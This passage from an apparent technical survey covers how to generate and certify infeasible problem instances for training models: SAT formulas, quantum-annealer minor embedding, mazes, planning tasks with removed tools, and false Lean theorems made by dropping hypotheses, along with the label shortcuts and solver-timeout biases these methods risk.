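Rejection sampling keeps easy instances along with hard ones. Four 1s can't make more than 4, and six 1s can't make more than 9, so a model can reject either set for any larger target without a search. Six numbers allow so many expressions that unsolvable sets are rarer, and such extreme cases may make up a larger share of them. If the builder then balances the solvable and unsolvable classes, small repeated numbers could become a clue that a set is unsolvable.

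UnsolvableQA has 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles for training, and the same number of each for testing. For several of its other puzzle types, Peng and colleagues create the unsolvable instances by inserting an obstacle or a conflict.

### Fitting a problem onto quantum hardware

*Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies solver labelling to the practical task of fitting problems onto a quantum annealer, on which solvers often run out of time. A quantum annealer searches for the best values of many interacting variables. Its physical units, called qubits, each connect to only a few others, so most problems don't fit onto it directly. Instead, a program represents each variable by a chain, a connected group of qubits that act as one. Chains must not overlap, and if two variables interact, a connection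 must join their chains.

This task is called minor embedding. The problem graph has a vertex for each variable and an edge for each interaction, and the hardware graph has a vertex for each qubit. For example, a triangle fits into a square of qubits numbered 1 to 4. The first vertex goes on qubit 1, the second on qubit 2, and the third on the chain of qubits 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues allow at most three qubits per chain, because long chains are less reliable.

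Their integer program starts from a list of all possible chains. The variable x_iC is 1 if problem vertex i uses chain C, and 0 otherwise. The program minimizes the number of qubits used, subject to three sets of constraints:

$$\sum_C x_{iC} = 1 \quad \text{for each problem vertex } i,$$

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{C \ni j} x_{iC} \le 1 \quad \text{for each qubit } j,$$

$$x_{iC} \le \sum_{D \in \Gamma(C)} x_{kD} \quad \text{for each chain } C \text{ and each pair of neighbours } i, k.$$

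The first set gives every vertex exactly one chain, and the second keeps the chains from overlapping. The third requires that if vertex i uses chain C, its neighbour k uses a chain in Γ(C), the set of chains connected to C. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether this program has a solution is NP-complete, even when the list of chains is given.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, solves the program. To save time, it starts without the third set of constraints and adds a constraint from that set only when a candidate solution violates it. The label is still correct, because adding constraints never makes an infeasible program feasible.

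The formulation strongly affects how many labels the solver produces. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with an earlier one on instances that at least one of the two had settled. Given 60 seconds per instance, the solver certified all the infeasible instances with their formulation and 6.2% with the earlier one.

### Ruling out instances before solving

Some instances are so crowded that simple counting proves them infeasible. Suppose no qubit has more than Δ connections. The qubits in a chain of length s then have at most sΔ connection ends. Holding the chain together takes at least s − 1 connections, each of which uses two of these ends. The number of connections that leave the chain is therefore at most

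$$s\Delta - 2(s-1) = s(\Delta - 2) + 2.$$

A problem vertex with d neighbours needs at least d connections out of its chain. For Δ of at least 3, its chain must therefore contain at least (d − 2)/(Δ − 2) qubits, rounded up, and at least one in any case. An instance is infeasible if any of the following is true:

- Some vertex needs more than three qubits.
- The minimum chain lengths add up to more than the number of qubits.
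- The edges of the problem graph, plus the connections needed inside the chains, outnumber the hardware's connections.

One of the hardware graphs in the study has 24 qubits and 56 connections, with at most 6 connections per qubit. Suppose a problem has 11 variables that all interact with each other. Each variable has 10 neighbours, so it needs at least 2 qubits, and the total of 22 is within the limit. But the problem has 55 edges, and joining each variable's qubits into a chain takes at least 11 more connections. That makes at least 66 connections, and the hardware has only 56. The instance is therefore infeasible, and a checker can verify this with a few additions.

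With 10 variables, the same calculation gives 20 qubits and 55 connections, so the instance passes every test, but it is still infeasible. The hardware consists of three cells of eight qubits in a row. Removing the four qubits that link the middle cell to the other two leaves pieces of at most eight qubits. At least six of the ten chains don't use the removed qubits, and they must all lie in one piece because they are all connected to each other. Six chains on eight qubits include at least four single qubits, which would also have to be connected to each other, but no three qubits in a cell are all connected to each other. Passing these tests therefore doesn't prove that an instance is feasible, so instances that pass go on to Gurobi.

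Wang and colleagues ran this process on 20,000 instances. The quick checks and Gurobi together certified 4,816 as infeasible, but the appendix gives only this total, so the share that came from the quick checks is unknown. If that share is large, a model can get most of the infeasible instances right by comparing degrees and edge counts. The prompts make this easier because they list the degrees of each vertex's best-connected neighbours.

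### High accuracy without written reasoning

Wang and colleagues built 10,000 labelled instances for each of two tasks, minor embedding and colouring graphs with three colours. About half of each set was infeasible. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer either "no" or "yes" followed by a solution, with no intermediate reasoning. They also tested it with eight answers per instance, where the verdict was "yes" if any of the eight contained a valid solution and the majority answer otherwise. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

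| Test | Feasible instances | Infeasible instances | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, one answer | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Embedding, eight answers | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Embedding, new graph types | 99.8% | 75.6% | 87.7% |
| Colouring, one answer | 83.8% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Colouring, eight answers | 95.8% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Colouring, new graph types | 94.4% | 81.6% | 88.0% |

These figures measure only the yes-or-no verdict. With one answer per instance, the model produced a valid embedding for 11.2% of the feasible instances and a valid colouring for 2.3%. It usually reported correctly that a solution existed but failed to produce one. Its invalid embeddings were somewhat useful as starting points for a repair program. With eight answers to choose from, the program succeeded on 91.4% of feasible instances, compared with 87.2% from random starting points.

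Without fine-tuning, general-purpose models leaned heavily towards answering "no". The reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised every infeasible embedding instance but only 55.0% of the feasible ones, and it recognised only 28.3% of the feasible colouring instances. A high score on infeasible instances is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model can tell feasible instances from infeasible ones.

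For the new graph types, Wang and colleagues changed both the hardware layout and how they generated problem graphs. The fine-tuned model still recognised almost all the feasible embedding instances, but its accuracy on infeasible ones fell from 99.0% to 75.6%. This drop is easier to explain if the model had learned what infeasible instances looked like in its training data than if it had learned a general test of feasibility.

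The colouring results held up better, but that test was partly artificial. Sampling alone didn't produce enough infeasible graphs, so Wang and colleagues inserted four mutually connected vertices, which need four colours, into some of them. In most settings for one of the two graph types, each new vertex attaches to only two earlier ones, so one of the three colours is always free. Those graphs are three-colourable unless they contain an inserted group, so a model can classify them correctly by detecting that group.

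*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) notes that random graph colouring, like SAT, has a sharp threshold. For three colours, it lies at an average of about 4.7 neighbours per vertex. Wang and colleagues' colouring training data also covers more than the threshold, with averages from 3.0 to 5.2, so the average predicts many of the labels. They compared their model with other language models, but not with a simple rule based on this average.

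### What timeouts do to the data

The main objection to solver labelling is the time it takes. Near the threshold, an exact solver's running time grows exponentially, from a few seconds per pair of random formulas at 250 variables to an estimated day or more at 500. A builder who wants large instances has to set a time limit, and any instance that exceeds it stays unlabelled. Discarding those instances leaves only the ones that are easy for the solver.

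In the embedding study, about half of the 20,000 instances were unsettled after the quick-to-check conditions and 60 seconds of Gurobi. Wang and colleagues also ran minorminer, a fast program that can find embeddings but can't prove that none exists. It found embeddings for 2,105 instances that Gurobi hadn't solved, which left 7,798 instances, or 39% of the total, without a label.

Adding minorminer's solutions enlarges the dataset but skews it toward feasible instances. All 2,105 instances labelled this way are feasible, and no comparable method can label the hard infeasible ones. Every labelled instance that Gurobi could not solve is therefore feasible, and a model may learn to predict that hard-looking instances are feasible. This would fit the results on new graph types, where nearly all the errors were infeasible instances judged feasible, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

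Random formulas carry the same risk. If a builder labels satisfiable formulas with one of the fast solvers that Mu and Hoos tested and unsatisfiable ones with an exact solver, the largest formulas in the dataset will all be satisfiable. The builder can avoid this by keeping a satisfiable formula only if the exact solver also solved it. The dataset will still favour easy formulas, but it will do so in both classes.

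A more complete remedy is to use only sizes at which the solver always finishes, as the Game of 24 generator does. If some instances of a given size time out, the builder can drop that whole size instead of only the unfinished instances. Both remedies limit the dataset to small problems.

Wang and colleagues present their fine-tuned model as a way around slow solvers, but it can't replace an exact method as a source of new labels because it was trained on labels that such a method had produced. On infeasible embedding instances, the model gave the right verdict 99.8% of the time with eight answers, while Gurobi certified 17.2% as infeasible within 60 seconds, using an integer program written by a language model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the model gives its verdicts without proof.

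One advantage of solver labelling is that each run also measures how hard the instance was. Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, use this measurement to train language models to write difficult integer programs. The reward rises with the number of steps in the solver's search, with safeguards against making programs slower just by making them bigger or badly formulated. On problems about where to build facilities, the larger of their two models raised the median number of steps by a factor of 1.7 to 5. The reward is zero for infeasible programs, so the method doesn't produce any. A version for infeasible programs could reward the effort the solver needs to prove that no solution exists.

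### Guarding against solver bugs with proof logs

An exact solver can finish and still give a wrong answer because of a bug in its code. Winterer and colleagues found such wrong answers when they tested Z3 and CVC4. A checker can catch a wrong report of "satisfiable" by testing the assignment, but a wrong report of "unsatisfiable" comes with no assignment to test.

Proof logging provides the missing evidence. As the solver searches, it writes every clause it deduces to a file, and a separate program checks each one. For the four-clause formula on a and b, the solver first sets a to true. The clause (not a or b) then forces b to be true, which violates (not a or not b), so the solver logs the clause "not a", which means a must be false. With a false, (a or b) forces b to be true, which violates (a or not b). Neither value of a works, so the solver logs a contradiction.

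To check the first entry, the checker assumes the opposite, that a is true, and follows the forced values until it reaches the same violation. It then uses the first entry to check the second. The check doesn't require repeating the solver's search or explaining its guesses. If a bug leads the solver to log a clause that the checker can't confirm, the check fails and the builder discards the instance. The builder therefore has to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the solver.

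Wang and colleagues don't describe any proof logging for their labels, and *Natural Language Satisfiability* stores only the yes-or-no answer from Z3. For minor embedding, a SAT solver could decide each instance and log a proof, because the constraints translate directly into clauses. For example, the third set of constraints becomes "vertex i doesn't use C, or its neighbour k uses one of the chains connected to C".

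Such a proof would show that the formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the program that wrote it encoded the instance correctly. If that program left a chain off the list, it could turn a feasible instance into an unsatisfiable formula with a valid proof. Proof logs also grow with the length of the search, so the hardest instances have the largest files.

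## The case for changing a feasible instance as little as possible

Suppose two instances have the same length, vocabulary and style, and differ by one small edit that makes one of them infeasible. A rule based only on features that the edit doesn't change gives both the same label, so it gets one right and one wrong. On a dataset made up entirely of such pairs, it scores exactly 50%. To get both right, a model has to respond to the edit, which matters only because of how it interacts with the rest of the problem.

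Matched pairs protect even against clues that nobody has thought of. Sampling every formula at the same ratio of clauses to variables removes one clue, but someone first had to notice that the clause count predicts the label. With matched pairs, the builder only has to know what the edit changes. This also makes matched pairs useful for evaluation, which is how Zhang and colleagues use them.

### Flipping one literal

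Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, generate pairs of formulas to train NeuroSAT, a graph neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Their generator works as follows:

1. Draw a clause length of at least two, averaging a little over four. Pick that many different variables at random and negate each with probability 1/2.
2. Add the clause to the formula and run an exact solver.
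3. If the formula is still satisfiable, return to step 1. Otherwise stop and keep the formula as the infeasible instance.
4. Copy the formula and flip one literal in its last clause, by adding or removing a "not". The copy is the feasible instance.

The copy is always feasible. Let C be the last clause and F the formula before it. The solver had found that F has a solution. Every solution of F makes all the literals in C false, because a true literal would satisfy C and make the whole formula satisfiable. Flipping any literal in C therefore makes it true under the same solution, which now satisfies every clause.

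In the four-clause example, the first three clauses are (a or b), (a or not b) and (not a or b), and their only solution sets both variables to true. Both literals in the last clause, (not a or not b), are false under this solution, so the formula is infeasible. Flipping the first of these literals changes the clause to (a or not b), which is true under the same solution, so the formula is feasible again.

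The flipped clause here repeats one that the formula already had, so it rules out nothing. The proof shows that every solution of F always satisfies the flipped clause, so the copy has the same solutions as F. In a large formula, however, the flipped clause rarely repeats another one, so seeing that it is redundant takes reasoning. A single "not" in the last clause determines whether it rules out all the remaining solutions or none of them.

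Deleting the last clause would also make the formula feasible, but it would then be one clause shorter than the infeasible formula. The flip preserves the number of clauses, their lengths and the variables in each. It also adds a "not" as often as it removes one, because the generator is equally likely to produce negated and plain literals. A slight difference may remain, since the new literal is true in every solution of F and probably appears in F more often than its opposite. On average, the feasible formulas would then have a slightly larger imbalance between a variable's plain and negated occurrences.

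The solution of F certifies the feasible instance. The infeasible label depends on the solver's last run, so the builder needs a proof log only for that run. The builder can also skip most of the other runs, because the formula is still satisfiable whenever the latest solution satisfies the new clause. With these clause lengths, a given assignment violates a new clause about 9% of the time, so a formula with 200 clauses needs about 20 runs instead of 200. The last run still limits the method to sizes that an exact solver can handle.

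Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The 40-variable formulas have almost 200 clauses on average, and the two members of a pair differ in one literal out of about a thousand. An LSTM, which processes its input in sequence, couldn't get above 50% accuracy even on its training set. NeuroSAT, which is designed to ignore clause order and variable names, classified 85% of the test formulas correctly.

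NeuroSAT was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. It predicted "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until its internal state settled on a solution, then switched to "satisfiable" with high confidence. Selsam and colleagues could read a correct solution out of the network for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, so it had learned to search and not just to classify. But it never became confident that a formula was unsatisfiable, so a prediction of "unsatisfiable" meant only that it hadn't found a solution.

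They also trained the same architecture on another dataset, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained a small contradiction. That network learned to detect the contradictions instead of searching for solutions. This supports making small edits, because it shows that a network will use a planted pattern if there is one. It also shows a limit of the pairs, which taught the first network to find solutions but not to find reasons why none exists.

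### Blocking a maze

An edit makes a goal-directed task infeasible if it cuts off every route to the goal. The equivalent for a theorem is an edit that makes the statement false. In the maze below, S is the start, E is the exit, # is a wall, and moves go up, down, left or right.

```
S . . # .
. # . . .
. . . # E
```

Two routes lead out of the left-hand part of the maze, one along the top and one along the bottom. Both pass through the fourth cell of the middle row, so an obstacle there makes the maze unsolvable. If the obstacle is in the second cell of the top row instead, the bottom route is still open.

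Peng and colleagues make unsolvable mazes by generating a solvable maze, finding all the paths through it, placing an obstacle at a junction that every path shares, and verifying the result with breadth-first search. The search starts at S and keeps adding neighbouring open cells until none are left. In the example it finds eight cells, including S but not the exit. The list of these cells is a certificate that the maze is unsolvable. A checker only has to confirm that the list contains the start, leaves out the exit, and includes every open neighbour of each cell on it. These are the three conditions for an invariant in planning, where the invariant is "the current cell is on the list".

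The extra obstacle can still reveal the label. Peng and colleagues build their mazes with randomised depth-first search, which in its standard form produces exactly one route between any two cells. All such mazes of a given size have the same number of open cells, and the extra obstacle leaves fewer, so a model could spot the unsolvable mazes by counting open cells. To prevent this, a builder can add an obstacle to the solvable maze too, in a dead end where it doesn't block the solution. The two mazes then differ only in where the extra obstacle is.

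Some puzzles need a stronger check than reachability. For example, a connected graph may not have a Hamiltonian path, which visits every vertex exactly once. Peng and colleagues remove critical edges from graphs to create bottlenecks or disconnect them, and confirm with a SAT solver that no Hamiltonian path remains. If the edit disconnects the graph, a list of the vertices on one side is enough to prove this, but the proof for a subtler bottleneck may be a long solver log.

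### Swapping two tiles

In the 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle, legal moves never change whether the number of out-of-order pairs is odd or even, but swapping two tiles by hand always does. If the tiles are next to each other in reading order, the swap changes the count by one. If there are k other tiles between them, the swap is equivalent to 2k + 1 swaps of neighbours, an odd number. For example, in the solved position, swapping 7 and 8 creates one out-of-order pair, and swapping 1 and 8 creates thirteen.

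A generator can therefore produce a feasible instance and its infeasible partner without search. It scrambles the solved position with legal moves and stores the moves in reverse order as the solution. It then swaps any two tiles to get the infeasible partner, and counting the out-of-order pairs proves the label.

These pairs allow almost no shortcuts. Suppose the generator scrambles thoroughly enough to make all solvable positions equally likely, and then hides two tiles. The hidden tiles can fill their places in two equally likely ways, one solvable and one not. A rule that ignores even two of the eight tiles therefore can't do better than chance.

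However, a model can get every position right by learning to count out-of-order pairs, a skill that is useless for mazes or formulas. The edit forces the model to compute something about the whole board, but not necessarily to learn anything general about impossibility. It therefore makes sense to train on several puzzles with different invariants. Peng and colleagues use this puzzle only for testing.

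### Editing a planning task until no plan exists

In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) edit planning tasks to make them unsolvable as a way of repairing flawed workflows. The goal describes a state that should never occur, such as a bank approving an application that it has also escalated for review. If a plan reaches that state, the workflow has a flaw, and they change the actions until no plan does. A dataset builder can use the same methods to turn a solvable seed instance into an infeasible one.

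The method allows three kinds of edit: adding a precondition to an action, removing a variable from those the action makes true, and adding a variable to those it makes false. None of these can create a new plan. In the bank example, the plan is to submit the application, escalate it and then approve it directly. One edit makes "the client is safe" a precondition of direct approval. Another removes "escalated" from the effects of the escalation action.

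Pozanco and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the edits on 90 tasks. The simplest finds the initially false goal condition that the fewest actions can make true, then removes that effect from all of those actions. This was the fastest method and worked on all 90 tasks. The edited task is provably unsolvable because the condition starts false and no action can make it true. A checker can verify both facts by reading the task once.

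A model can learn to do the same check. To make the conflict less obvious, a builder can remove the effects that produce a fact that every plan needs at an earlier step. Suppose a robot must open a door to reach a parcel and needs a key to open it. If no action provides the key, the robot can't get the parcel, even though the action for picking up the parcel is unchanged.

An instance edited this way can still have a short proof that it is infeasible. The checker starts with the set of facts that are true initially, adds the effects of every action whose preconditions are already in the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. It never removes a fact, even if an action would make it false. This makes the task easier than the real one, so if the goal never appears in the set, the real task has no plan.

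Another method lists known plans and looks for the smallest set of edits that blocks them all. When the list contained ten plans, 50 of the 90 edited tasks were still solvable because other plans remained. With 100 plans, the method succeeded on 49 tasks. Listing every plan would guarantee the result, but the program ran out of memory on 43 tasks. Blocking the known plans therefore does not prove that a task is unsolvable. Cheng and colleagues' labels have the same weakness because they rely on recorded successful runs.

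Even the smallest edit that makes a task infeasible can involve many changes. On standard planning tasks, one change was often enough because every plan depended on the same fact. Synthetic tasks with many independent routes needed 6 changes at the smallest size and 11 at the next. Some edits also look strange. In a block-stacking task, one method added the precondition that block d sits on top of itself. A model could learn to treat such oddities as a sign of infeasibility, so the builder should rule them out or add similar ones to the feasible partner, on actions that its plan doesn't use.

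Pozanco and colleagues confirmed their edits by running a planner again, which works only if the planner finishes its search. *PDDLFuse* (Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli, 2025) generates new planning tasks and chooses each goal by taking random actions from the initial state, so a plan always exists. On its most complex tasks, one planner found a plan within 200 seconds in only 4 of 10 cases and another in 8 of 10.

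Edits can also change the initial state or the goal. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, 2023) makes solvable tasks unsolvable with one to four changes to the initial facts, such as removing a bus service between two cities. Restoring the deleted facts is one known way to repair each task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses several kinds of small changes, each with a simple explanation.

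| Task | Edit | Why no plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | Remove the only truck in the destination city | Nothing can carry a package from the airport to its address |
| Assigning traffic to servers | Lower a server's capacity below the load it must take | The load doesn't fit |
| Stacking blocks | Ask for a circular tower | Some block would have to be above itself |
| Moving balls with two grippers | Start with neither gripper free nor holding a ball | Picking up a ball needs a free gripper, and only dropping a ball frees one |

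### Removing tools from an agent

A builder can describe a tool-using agent's task as a planning task in which each tool is an action. The action's preconditions are what the tool requires, and its effects are what the tool changes. If the goal requires a fact that is false at the start, removing every action that can make it true makes the task provably infeasible, because no remaining action can make that fact true.

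The proof holds in the real environment only if the model of that environment includes everything the agent can do. For example, an agent has to delete a file and has tools for deleting files, reading files and running scripts. In the builder's model, only the deletion tool can delete the file, and running a script just produces output. Removing the deletion tool makes the task provably infeasible in the model, but the agent can still delete the file with a one-line script, so the "infeasible" label is false.

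In training, an agent that finds this script would get no reward. A certificate checker would not catch the error, because the certificate is correct for the model the checker was given.

The same gap appears in robotics. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a microwave task that a planner reported as unsolvable because its model had no action for starting the microwave. A language model identified the missing action, and the system added it and planned again. Caglar and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from cases where the planner's model is accurate and the task has no solution in the environment. Only those cases should count as infeasible in a training set.

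Formal verification helps with part of the problem. Wang and Abdulaziz translate planning tasks into timed automata, certify the result there, and prove the translation correct. But the planning task is someone's description of the environment, and the proof doesn't show that the description is complete.

Running the agent in a simulator that permits only the modelled actions can guarantee completeness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use a program that checks each action against a hidden planning model. A call to an unknown tool returns an error and changes nothing, so no unmodelled route exists. This makes the environment less realistic, because it has no scripts, web browser or other people.

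Four older models without built-in reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, recognised infeasibility in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, or about 9%. They made just one false infeasibility claim in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, so they rarely declared any task infeasible. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, 13 of their 22 correct verdicts were on the single task with the unusable grippers, so some small edits are much easier to notice than others.

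If the agent needs open-ended tools, the builder can make the model generous. In the file example, the model would let a script change any fact about any file. If the goal is unreachable even then, it is unreachable in reality, provided that the model overstates what every tool can do. Johnston's loosened linear systems use the same logic to prove that a graph doesn't exist. With the generous model, removing the deletion tool no longer makes the task infeasible, so the builder has to remove the script tool as well. The method misses some infeasible tasks, but it doesn't label feasible tasks as infeasible.

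In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) rule out alternative solutions by removing a critical tool and wording the task so that the agent must use it. Their general condition for infeasibility is that a prerequisite is missing and the agent can't recover it from the context or from other tools. The hard part is establishing that the agent can't recover it, and they don't use a formal model of the environment to do so.

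Requiring the missing tool also makes the contradiction easier to find, because a model only has to compare the request with the list of tools. Even so, the refusal rates of the 12 models tested ranged from 2% to 75% on these tasks, and were between 60% and 80% on tasks with contradictory constraints.

### Instances far from the feasibility boundary

The main objection to small edits is that they produce only instances close to the boundary between feasible and infeasible, since a single edit separates the two members of a pair. For example, every infeasible formula generated by Selsam and colleagues has an assignment that violates just one clause, and each of their feasible formulas could be made infeasible by adding one clause.

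Other infeasible instances are much further from the boundary, and a model trained only on near misses has no examples of them in its training data. For a random formula with 100 variables and 800 clauses of three literals each, the expected number of assignments that violate eight clauses or fewer is about 0.00004. Almost every such formula therefore needs changes to at least nine clauses before it has a solution. Practical requests can also be impossible by a wide margin, such as an order for 60 units from a factory that can make only 5.

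An infeasible instance that is one small edit away from feasibility isn't necessarily hard, and a model that succeeds on these near misses may still fail on other instances. Random formulas far above the satisfiability threshold are easier for exact solvers than those near it, but distance from feasibility doesn't determine difficulty in general. Removing the clause that requires one pigeon to have a hole makes the pigeonhole formula feasible, yet resolution has no short proof that the original is infeasible. A formula with a planted eight-clause core is also one clause away from feasibility, but a simple scan finds its contradiction.

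A builder can extend the method by making more or larger edits. In a maze, the builder could place five obstacles at junctions that every path shares, and five in dead ends in the solvable version. In a linear program, the builder can increase the margin δ by which the constraints conflict.

Formulas are harder to enlarge without changing their feasibility. Adding random clauses to an infeasible formula keeps it infeasible, but adding the same clauses to its feasible partner soon removes the last solutions. The builder could add only clauses that a stored solution satisfies, but then the two formulas would have different kinds of clauses.

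A cleverer edit can't completely avoid this trade-off, because a formula that needs nine changes to become feasible has no feasible partner one change away. Matched pairs can therefore cover only instances near the feasibility boundary. For infeasible instances further away, the builder needs another generator and another way to control surface features.

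## Turning theorems and mathematics problems into false or contradictory ones

A builder who edits a maze or a small formula can run an exact solver to check whether it still has a solution. Mathematics has no such solver, because no program can decide every statement about the natural numbers. A builder who edits a true theorem therefore may not know whether the result is false.

### Dropping an assumption

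The most obvious edit is to remove one of a theorem's assumptions, which mathematicians call hypotheses. Here are two theorems about natural numbers:

- If ac = bc and c ≠ 0, then a = b.
- If a + c = b + c and c ≠ 0, then a = b.

Without the hypothesis c ≠ 0, the first statement is false. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, both products are 0, but a and b differ. The second statement stays true, because subtracting c from both sides works for every c. Removing the hypothesis therefore produces an infeasible instance only from the first statement.

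In a theorem, everything that satisfies the hypotheses also satisfies the conclusion. Adding a hypothesis leaves fewer cases to cover, so the old proof still works. Removing one brings in new cases, but the statement becomes false only if the conclusion fails in at least one of them, and someone has to find that case.

Generating true theorems is easier because a program can build the new proof from existing ones. *Alchemy* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaces part of a Lean theorem with an equivalent expression or with a condition that implies it. For example, "a > c and b > d" can replace the hypothesis "a + b > c + d". The program then assembles a proof from the existing ones, and Lean checks it. This expanded Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, from about 110,000 theorems to more than 6 million. A program that drops hypotheses can't reuse the old proof this way and needs a new counterexample.

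Some edits to a theorem's conclusion guarantee a false statement. If a theorem establishes that a quantity equals 55, the claim that it equals 56 is false, and the original proof supplies most of the disproof. A generator can also negate the whole theorem. But if most of the original theorems begin with "for all", most of their negations begin with "there exists", so the opening words reveal the label.

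### False, unproved and independent

A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it went unproved for more than 350 years. A failed search for a counterexample is also inconclusive. George Pólya's 1919 conjecture about prime factors wasn't disproved until 1958, and its smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. A dataset builder therefore has no grounds for labelling a statement true or false until it has been proved or disproved.

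Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which is the statement that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, the hypothesis is independent of them, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. Proving it from those axioms is then impossible, however long the search, but that doesn't make the hypothesis false.

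Independence can even imply that a statement is true. This holds for any claim that every natural number has some property a program can test. If such a claim were false, some number would fail the test, and checking that number would disprove the claim. So if the claim is independent, it has no counterexample, and labelling it false would be a mistake.

The label "false" is certain only when a proof checker has accepted a proof of the negation. If the axioms are consistent, the original statement then has no proof. A dataset builder who wants certain labels has to exclude every other candidate, even those that seem unlikely to be true.

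### Generating counterexample problems in Lean

Li and colleagues drop hypotheses on a large scale to train models to find counterexamples. They built a new Lean tactic, a command that transforms a statement or advances a proof. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Take a theorem with a Lean proof and remove any hypotheses that the proof doesn't use.
2. Drop one of the remaining hypotheses.
3. Negate the result, which turns it into the claim that a counterexample exists.

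For the multiplication theorem, the new problem is to prove that there are natural numbers a, b and c with ac = bc and a ≠ b. A model can propose a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, and Lean can check the proof.

The first step filters out some hypotheses that the theorem doesn't need. If the proof of the addition theorem subtracts c from both sides, it never uses c ≠ 0, and the filter removes that hypothesis. But a proof can also use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. Someone could multiply both sides of a + c = b + c by c, subtract c² to get ac = bc, and then cancel c, which requires c ≠ 0. The filter would keep the hypothesis, and dropping it would produce a statement that is still true and so has no counterexample.

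The procedure produced about 575,000 candidate problems from about 322,000 seed theorems. It took an average of 0.3 to 0.71 seconds per theorem, depending on the source.

#### A reward for partial progress

For each problem, Qwen3 8B proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B tries to turn it into a Lean proof. Most attempts fail early in training, so rewarding only complete proofs would give the models little to learn from.

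Li and colleagues therefore add a second, easier target: proving that something violates the dropped hypothesis. Every real counterexample must violate it, because otherwise it would satisfy all the original hypotheses and contradict the original theorem. In the reward, the main target has a weight of 0.8 and the easier one has a weight of 0.2.

For the multiplication theorem, the easier target is a case with c = 0. The values a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 meet it, but they aren't a counterexample because a equals b. The same values would meet the easier target for the addition theorem, which has no counterexample. A partial reward is therefore useful for training but isn't evidence that the candidate is false.

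One of their examples comes from a machine-written proof of a contest problem. A sequence of integers follows the rule

$$x(n) = x(n-1) - x(n-2) + x(n-3) - x(n-4),$$

with x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375. The theorem says that if x(13) isn't 420, then x(14) isn't 523. The rule gives x(14) = x(13) + 103, so without the hypothesis about x(13) the statement is false. Setting x(13) = 420 gives x(14) = 523, and a sequence that repeats every ten terms satisfies all the conditions.

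In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues negated this statement incorrectly and asked for a sequence in which x(14) isn't 523. They presented a sequence with x(14) = 0 as a correct answer, but that sequence agrees with the theorem's conclusion, so it doesn't refute the theorem. They corrected the example in October 2026. As with the misformalised Poincaré conjecture, Lean could not have caught this mistake by itself.

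#### How many candidates were false

Li and colleagues held out 3,000 candidates for validation. The table gives the share for which each system proved that a counterexample exists.

| System | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, trained with both targets | 49.8% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Both models, trained with the main target only | about 43% | about 46% | about 47% |
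| Both models before this training | 26.2% | 36.2% | 40.4% |
| Leanabell-Prover | 25.4% | 36.0% | 39.9% |
| STP | 23.7% | 33.2% | 37.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 14.0% | 31.1% | 38.2% |
| Kimina-Prover (distilled) | 9.8% | 25.3% | 35.8% |

The paper gives no total for how many of the 575,000 candidates are false. The trained models refuted about 1,620 of the 3,000 held-out candidates within nine attempts. If that set is representative, the same models could prove roughly 310,000 of all the candidates false. Some of the undecided 46% may be true because the dropped hypothesis was unnecessary, and others may be false but too hard for these models to refute.

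Undecided candidates do little harm in this kind of training because a model earns the main reward only for a proof that Lean accepts, so a true candidate only wastes attempts. If the model were rewarded for answering "false", every true candidate would teach it to make a mistake, and the dataset's builders would have to discard the undecided ones. The remaining false statements would be those that current provers can refute, much as time limits leave only the easier infeasible instances in solver-labelled data.

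Most of the improvement came from the prover getting better at formalising counterexamples, rather than from Qwen3 getting better at finding them. With one attempt, the trained prover reached 47.2% with the untrained Qwen3, while the trained Qwen3 reached 30.9% with the untrained prover.

The training carried over to problems that people had written. A model translated 1,058 problems from four textbooks of counterexamples into Lean. The trained models solved 302 of them within nine attempts, while the best of the other provers solved 224.

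### Provers that may answer with a disproof

A builder can also avoid labelling statements in advance by letting the prover return either a proof or a disproof and rewarding whichever one passes the checker.

Moalla and colleagues' h1 system works this way on some tasks. A language model edits a Lean file, using the error messages as feedback, and submits it as a finished proof. A separate validator compares the submission with the original statement and rejects any submission with unfinished steps or added assumptions. Where the task supports it, the validator also accepts a checked disproof. After a rejection, a model summarises the progress and the work continues until the budget runs out.

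Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 conjectures that a public collection listed as open. It proved eight of them. It also disproved incorrect formalisations of several others, including the Poincaré conjecture.

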